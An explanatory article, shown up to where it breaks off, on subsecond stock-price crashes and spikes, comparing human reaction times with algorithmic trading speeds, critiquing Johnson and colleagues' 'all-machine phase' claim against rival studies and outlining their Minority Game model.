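# Ultrafast machine ecologies: automated systems that interact faster than people can respond

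## What it means for machines to interact faster than people can respond

Automated systems trade shares, protect power lines, search networks for weak computers and answer one another's messages, often faster than a person can notice. Some researchers call a population of such systems a machine ecology, and describe it as ultrafast when its members respond to one another within a fraction of a second. Stock markets have the most detailed records of this, because their data feeds time prices to the millisecond (a thousandth of a second). On 4 November 2009 the share price of the bond insurer Ambac fell 14% in 25 milliseconds, in twenty consecutive downward steps of about a cent each, and then quickly recovered.

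Neil Johnson, a physicist at the University of Miami, and his collaborators used that fall to illustrate a much larger claim. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) argued that below about one second the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which only algorithms set prices. The argument depends partly on how fast people can respond, and the two figures used for this, 650 milliseconds and one second, are less certain than they look.

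### Latency, throughput and feedback

Latency is the delay between a signal and one system's response to it. Johnson and colleagues described what they called a technological arms race, whose products included a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and a transatlantic cable meant to save traders 5 milliseconds. Throughput is the number of actions a population of systems takes per unit of time. If N systems each finish one action every L seconds, together they take N/L actions a second. High throughput can therefore come from low latency or from large numbers of systems. One program with a latency of 10 milliseconds takes 100 actions a second, and so do 1,000 programs that each need ten seconds per action.

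A feedback loop exists when one system's output feeds another system, whose output comes back to the first. Suppose each round multiplies a disturbance by a factor g, so that after n rounds it is gⁿ times its original size. Johnson and colleagues give 2 milliseconds as an example of the shortest time in which market information updates, which would allow 500 rounds per second. With g at 1.01, the disturbance would be about 145 times its original size after one second. With g at 0.99, less than one per cent of it would remain. No real loop keeps g constant for 500 rounds, since prices cannot fall below zero and buyers come back. Still, the example shows that latency sets how many rounds take place in a given time, while the systems' responses determine whether those rounds amplify or damp a disturbance. Accounts of fast failures tend to conflate these two effects.

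Intervention time is the time people need to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, plus the time the action takes to work. Even an operator who presses the stop button at once must wait for whatever the system has already sent to be processed. Interaction is machine-paced when systems respond to one another faster than a person can notice, decide and act. In a mixed human-machine regime, events move slowly enough for human decisions to affect them.

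### The order book, and what "ecology" means

A price can fall twenty steps in 25 milliseconds without anyone changing their mind about the company. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, each at a stated price. Suppose the waiting buyers want 200 shares at $10.00, 300 at $9.99, 100 at $9.95 and 400 at $9.80. Someone then sends an order to sell 1,000 shares immediately at whatever price is available. The order uses up the best offer, then the next, and so on until the last shares sell at $9.80. The seller gets an average of about $9.91, and the market price has dropped 2%. Traders call a book liquid if it can absorb a large order without the price moving much, and thin if it can't, as in this example. If other programs respond to the drop by selling too, or by cancelling their own offers to buy, the next sell order meets fewer buyers and pushes the price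 down further, starting a feedback loop. Johnson and colleagues had price data but not the traders' identities, so their data cannot show whether one large order or a chain of responses emptied the book in Ambac's shares.

The word "ecology" here describes many programs trading through one order book. Ecologists study populations that compete for limited resources, where the success of each way of living depends on what the others do. Similarly, a trading strategy may be profitable while few programs use it, but when many adopt it at once, their orders pile up on one side of the market. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) generalised the idea, proposing that scientists observe algorithms, including simple ones, in the surroundings where they operate, as biologists observe animals. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) extends it to mixed populations, whose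 collective outcomes nobody can deduce from the people or the machines alone, and calls on regulators to govern the "ecological diversity" of the mixture. The word is an analogy, since trading programs do not breed and their owners can rewrite or withdraw them overnight. But it has a testable implication, that a program may behave well on its own and badly among others, so testing programs one at a time will miss the fault.

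### How fast people are

People respond fastest when they expect one signal and have one thing to do. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, showed 1,469 New Zealand adults a bull's-eye on a screen every second or two and asked them to press a button as soon as it appeared. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after a correction for delays in the screen and mouse. By subtracting the time each person needed to start a finger movement, they estimated that detection alone took about 131 milliseconds, roughly five times as long as Ambac's fall.

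People take more than twice as long to respond when they must choose between responses. In a companion experiment reported in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,466 adults to press one button for a blue P and another for a blue F, an orange P or an orange F. They took 550 milliseconds on average, from 472 in the youngest group to 590 in the oldest, and pressed the wrong button 6.5% of the time. Easier choices take less time. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, participants only had to match an arrow to the left or right key, and the younger group averaged 365 milliseconds and the older group 414, though they were asked to answer within half a second.

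Clutter slows people further. *Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search* reports that, in virtual scenes of medium and high complexity, young adults took an average of 0.84 to 0.97 seconds to select the correct target after their eyes settled on it, and older adults took 1.29 to 1.61 seconds. These times don't include finding the target, and the participants already knew what to look for.

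A team takes much longer to diagnose an unfamiliar fault than a person takes to react to a signal, and there is no standard laboratory figure for it. The time depends on who is on duty, what their instruments show and whether anyone has seen the fault before. The American trading firm Knight Capital needed about 45 minutes to stop its malfunctioning software in August 2012.

### The grandmaster's 650 milliseconds and the one-second figure

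Johnson and colleagues write that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, not counting any physical reaction. They cite a 1995 book by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma and a 2009 report on delays in control systems. The figure probably goes back to an experiment that Saariluoma published in 1984, which *Checking Chess Checks with Chunks* (Smith, Gobet and Lane, 2009) describes. Two beginners, three unrated amateurs, two experts and one grandmaster looked at sixty positions, each with only a white king and one black piece, and pressed a key to report whether the king was in check. The grandmaster took about a third of the beginners' average time.

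If this is the source, the experiment differs in several ways from how the figure is used for the stock market. The players judged check, which the side under attack can still answer, rather than checkmate, which ends the game. They knew the question before each position appeared, and the board was almost empty. Only one grandmaster took part, so it is unclear how typical the figure is even of grandmasters. The figure would also include the key press, whereas Johnson and colleagues present it as the time before any physical response. Smith and colleagues allow 200 milliseconds for the first reaction to the stimulus and the key press together.

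Smith and colleagues also built a computer model of the task, which bears on whether a grandmaster's speed is relevant to traders. The model stores familiar patterns of pieces, which psychologists call chunks. If it has stored a position, it takes about 10 milliseconds to retrieve whether the king is in check. Otherwise it traces the attacker's move square by square and then traces it back again, which is assumed to take 100 milliseconds to begin a move and 50 to 100 for each square. The model took 1,320 milliseconds with 100 stored chunks and 606 with 100,000. These results are within about 200 milliseconds of the human ones, which Smith and colleagues had to read off a published graph. A king and one enemy queen, rook, bishop or knight can stand in only 16,128 arrangements, so a strong player may know most of them. If this explanation is right, grandmasters are fast because they have seen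 the pattern before, and a trader facing an unprecedented price movement is closer to a beginner.

The one-second figure has a different weakness, because Johnson and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. Early in the paper, it is roughly the shortest time in which a person can notice a cue and physically react in many areas of activity. Later, it is a typical reaction time for someone who is neither highly trained nor fully attentive, such as an ordinary motorist. Ordinary adults in the experiments above chose between two buttons in 550 milliseconds, which rules out the first description as a general limit. The second is reasonable. *Research on drivers' reaction time in different conditions* reports that drivers took on average twice as long to react on real roads as in the laboratory, and twice 550 milliseconds is a little over a second. The tasks differ, so the match is only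 rough.

Even as a typical value, one second is not a sharp limit on human response. In the choice experiment by Woods and colleagues, a single person's reaction times varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 162 milliseconds, and times also differed between people. Human influence on a fast process should therefore fade gradually as events get shorter. Below roughly 200 milliseconds, almost nobody can respond to an event after it begins. By one second, an alert person waiting for a known signal has had time to press a button, but someone surprised by an unknown one is probably still working out what happened. Ambac's fall was too fast for people to respond to by any of these measures. Reaction times alone cannot rule out human involvement in a fall that takes 900 milliseconds.

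### One scale

The table sets these human times beside some machine processes. The entries without a named source are orders of magnitude.

| Time | Process | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 microseconds | A chip prepares a trade | Johnson and colleagues |
| 25 milliseconds | Ambac's shares fall 14% | Johnson and colleagues |
| Tens of milliseconds | Protection equipment detects and cuts off a short circuit on a power grid | |
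| 231 milliseconds | A person presses a button at an expected flash | Woods and colleagues |
| 550 milliseconds | A person chooses between two buttons | Woods and colleagues |
| Seconds | A language model writes a short reply | |
| Minutes | A fast computer worm spreads across the internet | |
| Tens of minutes or more | A team diagnoses an unfamiliar fault | |

People may fail to stop the worm in time even though it takes hundreds of times longer to spread than a person takes to react. Somebody first has to work out what is happening, find the right button and have the authority to press it, and by then the worm may have reached most of the machines it can infect. Reaction time sets the minimum for intervention time, but is usually a small part of it.

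### Outrun operators, fast loops and sheer volume

People lose the ability to intervene in three different situations, and the remedies differ. In the simplest, one automated system acts faster than its operator can respond. Cars that hand control back to the driver are a well-studied case. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies. Drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing another visual task, when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. Intervention time therefore depends partly on design and practice. The average take-over time and the spread also rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver make some drivers very slow. Many studies in this field measure only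 the time until the driver first touches the brake or the wheel, when the driver may not yet understand what is happening on the road. In this situation, though, one person is in charge of one machine, and stopping it in time ends the problem.

Systems that react to one another are a harder case because no operator controls the whole loop. Each trading firm can switch off its own program while the others keep running, but if that program was supplying offers to buy, switching it off leaves even fewer orders in the order book. Every program may be working as its owner intended. Johnson and colleagues observe that financial markets have no real-time controller, and conclude that protection has to come from rules chosen in advance.

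Automated systems can outpace human supervisors through volume, even when each action is slow. If 1,000 language-model agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) each posted one message every thirty seconds, a person could read and answer any one message before its sender posted again. Together, however, the agents would produce 2,000 messages a minute. A reader who spent ten seconds on each would get through six a minute, so keeping up would take more than 300 readers. Automatic filters can reduce the number of messages people have to read, but they may discard an important one.

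One can find out what speed contributes in a given case by asking what would happen if the same systems ran a hundred times slower. An operator who had been too slow to respond would usually regain control. In the trading loop with g at 1.01, each round would last 200 milliseconds instead of 2, and a disturbance would grow by 5% in the first second instead of 145-fold. It would still grow 145-fold in a hundred seconds if nobody intervened, so the growth comes from how the programs respond, and their speed leaves people no time to interrupt it. The thousand agents would post 20 messages a minute, still three times what one reader can follow.

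## The 18,520 price jumps that lasted under 1.5 seconds

Ambac's fall in November 2009 was one of 18,520 such events that Johnson and colleagues found in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011. They searched price records from Nanex, an Illinois market-data company, and Nanex's Eric Hunsader was a co-author. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, with the price ticking down at least ten times before it ticked up. A spike was the same pattern in the upward direction. On 1 October 2010, for example, shares of the computer maker Super Micro rose 26% in 25 milliseconds, in 31 consecutive steps. Later researchers mostly call both kinds ultrafast extreme events (UEEs) or mini flash crashes.

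Johnson and colleagues found about 14 events per trading day, though the average means little because the events came in bursts. Crashes and spikes occurred about equally often. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

The shortest durations may be imprecise. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied 5,140 events and put them at 27.75% of all those reported for 2006 to 2011. That implies a total of about 18,520, so they and Johnson and colleagues probably used the same Nanex list. The time stamps in Golub and colleagues' data are precise only to 25 milliseconds. The Ambac and Super Micro moves were both recorded as lasting exactly 25 milliseconds, which may reflect one step of the clock. This matters little for a change that Johnson and colleagues place at 650 milliseconds, but it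 makes the exact speed of the fastest events uncertain.

### What changed between 2012 and 2013

The study's 2012 preprint calls the events "black swans", a popular term for rare and extreme surprises. The 2013 version, "Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time", calls them "ultrafast extreme events" and keeps the count of 18,520. According to Laly and Petitjean (2019), in *Mini Flash Crashes*, it also argues that the events cannot be chance, because they are typically more than 30 standard deviations larger than the average price movement on either side.

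This argument depends on price changes following something like a bell curve, and they don't. Johnson and colleagues note in the preprint that price movements follow power laws over longer timescales. If, for illustration, the frequency of larger moves falls with the cube of their size, a move of 30 standard deviations is 1,000 times rarer than a move of 3, which is not rare in a market with millions of trades a day. The 30 standard deviations do show that each event stands out from the trading around it.

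The preprint's model assumes there is no outside news, which is easier to defend for shorter events. By 2013 Johnson and colleagues were arguing that news was unlikely to have driven the events, because they were so fast and prices recovered so quickly. That seems right for a move that takes 25 milliseconds and then reverses. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson explained the events by saying that algorithms tend to adopt the same behaviour and so form a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market. A later section covers the mathematical model behind this idea.

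### The banks and the crisis of 2008

The ten stocks with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions. The preprint's abstract calls them major international banks, but its text doesn't list them. Johnson and colleagues connect this with the financial crisis by comparing the jumps to tiny cracks in an aircraft's skin, and the market's collapse in 2008 to a large break that such cracks can accompany and sometimes precede. They conclude from this that regulators can't treat very short and very long timescales separately, since a rule aimed at one may cause trouble at the other.

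The dates give little support to the idea that the cracks came before the crisis. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Golub and colleagues counted 1,058 events in that month, 2,919 in October and 672 in November. A quarter of the events in five years fell within those three months, and most of those came after the crisis had become acute. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues found the same surge in separate records and attributed it to the crisis (*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, 2018).

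Part of the surge comes from defining a jump by a fixed 0.8% threshold. Prices were far more volatile in October 2008 than in 2006, so a move of 0.8% was much less unusual, and the threshold would catch more events even if programs interacted in the same way. A threshold that rose and fell with recent volatility would separate the effect of larger price swings from any change in how programs interacted.

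The concentration in banks may have a similar explanation. Braun and colleagues looked at 478 companies in the S&P 500 index during 2007 and 2008. Financial companies had an average of 33.35 events each, against 14.36 for energy companies, the next most affected sector, and 3.21 for makers of everyday consumer goods. Morgan Stanley alone had 717. These stocks may simply have had thin order books. In a comparison of typical order books, Goldman Sachs had many empty price levels and Apple had hardly any, and in 2008 Goldman had 124 events while Apple had nine. So the crisis probably caused most of the events in bank shares, by making those shares volatile and hard to trade. The events may also have done some harm to the banks, but two curves rising together can't establish this.

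### The power law and where it stops fitting

The claim of an all-machine phase rests on how the distribution of event sizes changes with duration. In a power law with exponent α, the share of events larger than some size x is proportional to x^(1−α). If α is 3, doubling x divides that share by four. Such a distribution has no typical size, and very large events remain possible.

Johnson and colleagues chose a minimum duration, τ, and fitted a power law to the sizes of all events that lasted at least that long, which gave a value for α. They then computed a goodness-of-fit value p, between 0 and 1, which is roughly how often data from a true power law would fit as badly as the real data. Next they lowered τ to include shorter events and fitted again. They did this separately for crashes and spikes.

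When τ was above one second, p was near 1. As shorter events were included, the distribution moved away from a power law over what Johnson and colleagues call a remarkably short range. They put the transition at 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They think people help set prices in the longer events, as they do over minutes and days, where power laws also appear. Below the transition, they suggest, people no longer take part, many programs use the same few simple strategies, and price moves of some sizes stop occurring.

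They suggest the two numbers differ because most investors own shares, so they see a sudden fall as dangerous and act as fast as they can. A sudden rise is pleasant and needs no quick response, so people begin to matter only in somewhat longer spikes.

### Sample size, the filter and the match with human speed

A value of p near 1 means only that the test did not detect a poor fit, and a poor fit is harder to detect in a small sample. This is a serious difficulty here, because each reduction in τ adds more events than the one before. No published count by duration is detailed enough to settle the matter, but the sample sizes can be roughly estimated. If the number of events falls exponentially with duration, at the rate implied by the tenfold drop between the 100–200 and the 900–1,000 millisecond bands, about 800 of the 18,520 would last longer than a second, and about 2,600 longer than 650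 milliseconds. If half of these are crashes and half are spikes, the fit for crashes uses about 400 events at τ = 1 second, 1,300 at 650 milliseconds and 9,000 when all events are included.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common test of fit, measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the fitted one. For n events it rejects the fit, at the usual 5% level, when the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 6.8 percentage points for 400 events, 3.8 for 1,300 and 1.4 for 9,000. (The limits are lower when the curve is fitted to the same data, but they shrink in the same way.) If crash sizes departed from an exact power law by 3 percentage points at every duration, the fit would pass easily at one second. It would begin to fail at about 2,000 events, which on the same rough count means a τ of about half a second. The fit could therefore collapse in the region that Johnson and colleagues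 identify even if the events did not change with duration at all.

Sample size may not explain the transition. Johnson and colleagues plot the fitted exponent as well as p, and they write that other statistical measures show the same transition. A systematic shift in the exponent would be harder to blame on sample size. Drawing equal numbers of events from each band of duration and fitting each band separately would show whether the short bands still fail the test of fit. Separate bands would also avoid the overlap in the current method, where the set for any τ includes all the longer events.

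The filter that defines an event may also shape the distribution. US exchanges price most shares in steps of a cent, so ten steps in one direction move the price by at least ten cents, which is more than 0.8% for any share under $12.50. Ambac's fall of 22 cents was 14% of its price, so its shares stood at about $1.57 and their smallest possible event was over 6%. The distribution of sizes therefore combines stocks with different minimum sizes, and it need not be a power law even if each stock follows one. If low-priced shares have more of the very short events than expensive ones, the shape would change with duration for a reason unrelated to people. Repeating the fit for shares in a narrow price range would test this.

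Most transitions that Johnson and colleagues could have found would have matched some human reaction time. They considered only events under 1.5 seconds, so any transition had to lie between zero and 1.5 seconds, and human reaction times run from about 0.2 seconds to over a second, depending on the task. The 650-millisecond figure probably goes back to a single chess grandmaster.

The proposed mechanism also doesn't fit the timing. If a crash lasts 700 milliseconds and a trader who is ready for it needs 550 to choose whether to buy or sell, as in the two-button experiment, the trader can affect only the last 150 milliseconds. A trader who isn't expecting the crash can't affect it at all. If people shape crashes that last 650 milliseconds or more, they must do so in some way other than reacting to them, perhaps by placing the orders that start them.

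Investors' dislike of losses is one possible reason why the two transitions differ. Another is that crashes may run faster than spikes. Laly and Petitjean measured 192 events of up to 2.5 seconds that Nanex listed between May 2011 and September 2014. Downward events lasted 716 milliseconds on average and upward ones 957, a statistically significant difference. (Their abstract states the opposite, but the tables are clear.) If crashes do run faster, any change of shape that depends on the mix of short and long events would appear at a shorter duration for crashes. The sample is small and its events are unusually large, so this explanation is tentative.

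Some tests of the human explanation would be stronger than a match between two numbers. Human reaction times did not change between 2006 and 2011, while trading systems got faster, so if human limits set the transition, it should stay at the same duration in every year. Human reaction time would be a poor explanation if the transition moved with the speed of the machines, or if it shifted when researchers allowed events of up to, say, five seconds.

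### Sweep orders and a rule that protects only the best price

Johnson and colleagues doubted that regulation caused the jumps, because a rule that restricts falling prices, such as the uptick rule on short selling, could not produce equal numbers of crashes and spikes. Golub and colleagues pointed to a rule that works the same way whether prices rise or fall.

US shares trade on many exchanges at once. The Order Protection Rule forbids a trade on one exchange at a worse price than the best one displayed on another, but it protects only the best price on each exchange. In the previous section's thin order book, selling 1,000 shares took the price from $10.00 to $9.80. Suppose a second exchange shows buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and 900 at $9.99. Someone with 1,100 shares to sell must send 100 to the second exchange, but may then sell the other 1,000 on the first, pushing the price there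 down to $9.80, without selling to the buyers at $9.99 on the second.

An intermarket sweep order lets a trader execute at one exchange immediately, without that exchange checking for better prices elsewhere. To comply with the rule protecting those prices, the trader also sends orders to every exchange that displays the best price. Trades from sweep orders carry a mark in the public record, which Golub and colleagues used to classify events. They counted an event as started by sweep orders if all its trades had the mark, except for opening trades within the best prices of the previous second. Sweep orders started 3,488 of the 5,140 events, or 67.85%. Another 4.64% began when an exchange automatically forwarded part of an ordinary order elsewhere and filled the rest itself. The other 27.51% fitted neither description. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds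 through 58 trades, and the last 57 had the sweep mark.

The sample was not typical, because Golub and colleagues picked the four months with the most events (September to November 2008 and May 2010). A run of marked trades also doesn't prove that one trader sent them all. Still, the result undermines the intuition behind the ten-tick rule that ten price changes in a row come from ten decisions, since one sweep order can produce all of them.

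Golub and colleagues disagreed with Johnson and colleagues about the rule, but they too thought high-frequency traders had probably caused the events, because only brokers and traders with special access can send sweep orders. They acknowledged that this was speculation, since their records did not identify anyone.

Golub and colleagues also found something that resembles the feedback Johnson and colleagues have in mind. In 38% of the events, traders cancelled the best displayed offers before any trade reached them, and faster than the consolidated public feed could report. Only programs can do that, and when buyers withdraw, the next seller faces a thinner order book. These withdrawals were more common in shorter events, which is one of the few findings by any critic that concerns duration. But the statistical model behind that finding is poor. Golub and colleagues give its classification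 precision as 54.8%. If that is the share of events it sorted correctly, it did worse than always guessing "no withdrawal", which would have been right 62% of the time.

### One large order, or a thin book

Braun and colleagues used only price data to study 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008, during the financial crisis. They reasoned that a single large order moves the best available price in one jump, whereas many small orders from competing programs move it in many small jumps. A person can send a large order, but only algorithms can send many small ones within a second. So for each event, they found the largest single jump in the best price to buy or sell.

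In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, a single jump was at least 0.5%. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, a single jump was at least 0.8%, enough to meet the size requirement on its own. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues concluded in the published version that most events do not necessarily involve feedback between algorithms. This was more careful than their 2017 preprint, *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, which held that most events were "not primarily due to" high-frequency trading, a claim about who caused them.

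The evidence supports the more careful version, though even that needs some caution. The average crash in the study's data was 1.39% and the average spike 1.53%, so a jump of 0.5% is only about a third of a typical event, and something else moved the price the rest of the way. The data also recorded times only to the second, which is longer than most of the events lasted, so the researchers spread the trades evenly within each second and extended the limit from 1.5 to 2 seconds. A person could have sent the large order, but so could a program, since investment funds commonly use software to sell large holdings.

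Braun and colleagues define a large order by how far the price jumps, so a small order that meets an almost empty book counts as large. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr give good reason to think this often happens in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025). They repeated the analysis for 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years. They found 526 events in 2014, using time stamps accurate to a millisecond, and 1,461 in 2021, using time stamps accurate to a nanosecond. They then added up the shares traded from the start of each event until the price had moved 0.8%, and found that the biggest jumps went with small volumes. The gap between the best buying and selling prices also widened before the events began, a sign that waiting orders were already disappearing.

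On this account, a typical event begins when traders cancel waiting orders, which leaves gaps between the remaining prices, and an ordinary order then moves the price across one of them. Most of the events in both years came shortly after the main session opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when few orders are waiting. Henrichs and colleagues also argue that reactive programs could not have reinforced the moves much at these times because there was so little trading.

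The rise from 526 events in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021 is weak evidence of a worsening trend. On 28 January 2021 alone there were 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines, during the frenzy over GameStop and other shares that small investors had bought in bulk. Without them, the 2021 total is still nearly double that for 2014. In a rough comparison with the crisis years, using the same two-second limit, the 478 companies of 2007 and 2008 had about 5.8 events each per year, and the 100 stocks had 5.9 each in 2014 and 15.6 in 2021. The similarity between 5.8 and 5.9 may be luck, because the samples contain different stocks and the later ones include trading outside normal hours.

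| Study | Stocks and period | Events | Precision of time stamps | Main cause proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | US stocks, January 2006 to February 2011 | 18,520 | 1 millisecond, possibly 25 | Crowds of similar algorithms |
| Golub and colleagues | US stocks, September to November 2008 and May 2010 | 5,140 | 25 milliseconds | Sweep orders and a rule that protects only the best price |
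| Braun and colleagues | 478 large US companies, 2007 and 2008 | 5,529 | 1 second | Single large orders |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 US stocks, 2014 | 526 | 1 millisecond | Thin liquidity |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 100 US stocks, 2021 | 1,461 | 1 nanosecond | Thin liquidity |

Henrichs and colleagues also conclude that it doesn't matter whether people, high-frequency traders or other programs dominate the market, since the pattern looks similar in all the years they compared. They cite an estimate that algorithms handled 92% of US share volume in 2019. Their conclusion goes further than their evidence allows, because the public records do not show who placed or cancelled an order, and the pattern would also look similar across years if programs had dominated trading at timescales under one second throughout.

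### High-frequency traders in extreme moves

Some exchanges and regulators do know who is trading, and a few researchers have used their records. Laly and Petitjean describe a 2018 study by Brogaard and colleagues of more than 45,000 extreme moves on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009, using data that identified high-frequency traders. When a single stock moved sharply, these traders on balance supplied liquidity, buying from eager sellers and selling to eager buyers. Brogaard and colleagues found no evidence that they caused the moves. But when several stocks moved at once, the same traders took more liquidity than they supplied. Nasdaq had only 30 to 40% of the trading in the sample, so the high-frequency traders may have been supplying liquidity there while taking it on other exchanges.

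Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) reached a harsher conclusion in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, using complete order histories for 37 large French stocks in 2013. The French market regulator had classified every trader as a specialist high-frequency firm, an investment bank with high-frequency operations, or neither. Across 148 crashes, the main sellers at the start were the banks' fast programs trading with the banks' own money. In 121 of the crashes, only isolated stocks fell, and the banks' market-making programs, which commit to posting offers both to buy and to sell, bought some of what others were selling and lost about €2,800 per crash on average. The other 27 crashes happened on 17 April and 3 September, when 14 and 13 stocks fell together. In those crashes, the market-making programs also sold, and slower traders bought.

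The two studies disagree about who starts an extreme move because they define one differently. Brogaard and colleagues selected the largest price changes within ten seconds. Bellia and colleagues looked for sustained falls over roughly ten minutes, and found that the two methods mostly pick out different events. Both studies find that fast traders stop cushioning falls when many stocks drop together, which may be the firmest conclusion about high-frequency traders in this literature.

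Neither study is direct evidence about the 18,520 events. The French crashes lasted 9.5 minutes on average, nearly 400 times the 1.5-second limit, so people had ample time to step in. Bellia and colleagues also thought the early trading volume looked like a large sell order split into smaller pieces, so a large order and machine responses may both have contributed to the same crash.

In *Collective synchronization and high frequency systemic instabilities in financial markets*, Calcagnile, Bormetti and colleagues (2015) tracked 140 heavily traded US stocks in each year from 2001 to 2013. They counted a jump whenever a stock's one-minute price change exceeded four times its recent volatility. This threshold adjusts to volatility, which avoids the problem with the fixed 0.8% threshold. Jumps became rarer overall, but jumps that involved many stocks in the same minute became up to ten times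 as frequent as in 2001. Fewer than 40% of these shared jumps followed scheduled economic news.

Calcagnile and colleagues then asked whether the market was only doing the same things faster. If it was, a five-minute window in 2001 should contain about as many shared jumps as a one-minute window in 2013. It contained fewer, even for jumps across 30 or more stocks. So speed alone can't explain the change, and something had tied the stocks more closely together. Programs that trade many stocks at once are an obvious candidate, but the data don't show who traded, and unscheduled news could explain some of the remaining 60%. The scale also differs from that of Johnson and colleagues, whose events mostly hit one stock at a time. Braun and colleagues found more than one event in 9% of the seconds that had any. At 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008 there were eight, all crashes in energy companies' stocks.

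### What defenders can reply, and the records that would decide

Johnson and colleagues claim that events shorter than about 650 or 950 milliseconds differ from longer ones. Neither Braun and colleagues nor Henrichs and colleagues test this. Comparing 2008 with 2014 and 2021 doesn't test it either, because each of those years contains both short and long events. Braun and colleagues' time stamps are also too coarse to distinguish a 400-millisecond crash from a 900-millisecond one. If someone repeated the 2014 analysis separately for events shorter and longer than the proposed transition, and found that single jumps and thin order books explain both groups equally well, the case against a separate phase would be much stronger.

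A large order may set off a chain of machine responses, so the two explanations are compatible, and the cancelled offers in 38% of the events that Golub and colleagues studied are some evidence for this. But this combined explanation weakens the theory of Johnson and colleagues, who attribute the events to many programs choosing the same strategy at the same time, not to one order sweeping through the book. The rival studies cast more doubt on that mechanism than on the observation that subsecond events leave no time for anyone to react.

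The observation is modest on its own, since it would hold even if the sizes of such events followed a perfect power law. It is still disputed whether markets behave fundamentally differently once people are too slow to take part. The published evidence gives little reason to believe in a sharp transition, because the power-law fit could fail near the proposed transition for ordinary statistical reasons.

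Johnson and colleagues conclude their paper by saying that deciding between explanations may require the identity of trades and exchange details at the scale of a millisecond. The French records are an example of this kind of data. They give the history of every order from submission to execution or cancellation, stamped to the microsecond, with the class of the trader and a flag for whoever started each trade. For the US events, researchers would need the same records from all exchanges, along with the individual account behind each order and whether a person or a program sent it.

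With such records one could count the accounts that were selling during each crash. A single seller in most crashes would support the sweep-order explanation, while a dozen unconnected programs selling one after another would support the crowd explanation. The times of the cancellations would show whether buyers withdrew before the first sale, as Henrichs and colleagues suppose, or in response to it. One could test the reaction-time claim by looking for orders that people entered by hand after a crash had started. If there are hardly any in crashes that last between 650 milliseconds and 1.5 seconds, then people were no more able to respond to those than to the shorter ones, and their inability to respond cannot explain the change at 650 milliseconds.

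## The model of a switch from mixed trading to all-machine trading

Johnson and colleagues attribute the price jumps they studied to a mechanism they call strategy crowding. They support this with a small mathematical model in which crowding depends on the ratio of different strategies to traders. Johnson and Zhao (2012) give the fullest account of the model in *Brave new world*, a review that the British government commissioned for a project on the future of computer trading.

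### A market as a guessing game

The model grew out of the El Farol problem, a puzzle about a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't crowded. Each person decides every evening whether to go, based on recent attendance. No rule for deciding can work for everybody, because if everyone followed it, they would all go or all stay at home. The physicists Challet and Zhang simplified this problem into the Minority Game, in which agents repeatedly choose between two options and those in the smaller group win.

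In the market version, N agents choose at each step whether to buy or sell, and the price moves in proportion to the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. Agents in the minority profit because each order executes at the new price. Johnson and Zhao give the example of a trader who orders one share when the price is 10. If most others are selling, the price drops to 9 before the order executes, so the share costs 9. The trader then sells when most others are buying, and gets 10. A trader who goes with the majority both times buys at 11 and sells at 10. This reasoning fits traders who buy and sell within moments, but a long-term investor's profit depends mostly on how the price changes between the two trades.

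All agents see the same information, which is the direction of the last m price moves, with 0 for a fall and 1 for a rise. A strategy assigns "buy" or "sell" to each possible history of moves. If m is 2, there are four histories (00, 01, 10 and 11) and 16 strategies, but many of the strategies are nearly the same. Johnson and Zhao therefore keep only a set in which any two strategies are either exact opposites or agree on half of the histories. The set has 2^(m+1) strategies, so 8 when m is 2 and 16 when m is 3.

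Each agent receives a few strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. After every step, each strategy gains a point if it would have put its user in the minority and loses one if not. Each agent then acts on its highest-scoring strategy. Agents never communicate. In the version that Johnson and colleagues use for markets, an agent sits out when none of its strategies has done well enough recently.

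### Crowds and anticrowds

Agents who use the same strategy always make the same choice, so they trade as a block. How often this happens depends on the number of strategies per agent, which Johnson and colleagues write as η = 2^(m+1)/N.

With 1,000 agents holding two strategies each and m equal to 3, there are 16 strategies and η is 0.016. An agent holds the best-scoring strategy with a probability of 1 − (15/16)², or about 12%, and anyone who holds it uses it, so about 121 agents act as one crowd. The exact opposite of that strategy has the worst score, so only agents who drew it twice use it, which is about 4 in 1,000. These 4 are an anticrowd, because their trades always cancel part of the crowd's, leaving a net block of 117 agents. The eight pairs of opposite strategies, ordered from the pair with the best-scoring strategy, leave net blocks of 117, 102, 86, 70, 55, 39, 23 and 8.

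If the blocks choose their directions independently, their variances add. A block of n agents contributes a variance of n², so the standard deviation of the price move, σ, is the square root of 117² + 102² + … + 8², which is about 204. If each of the 1,000 agents tossed a coin instead, each would contribute a variance of 1, and σ would be √1,000, or about 32.

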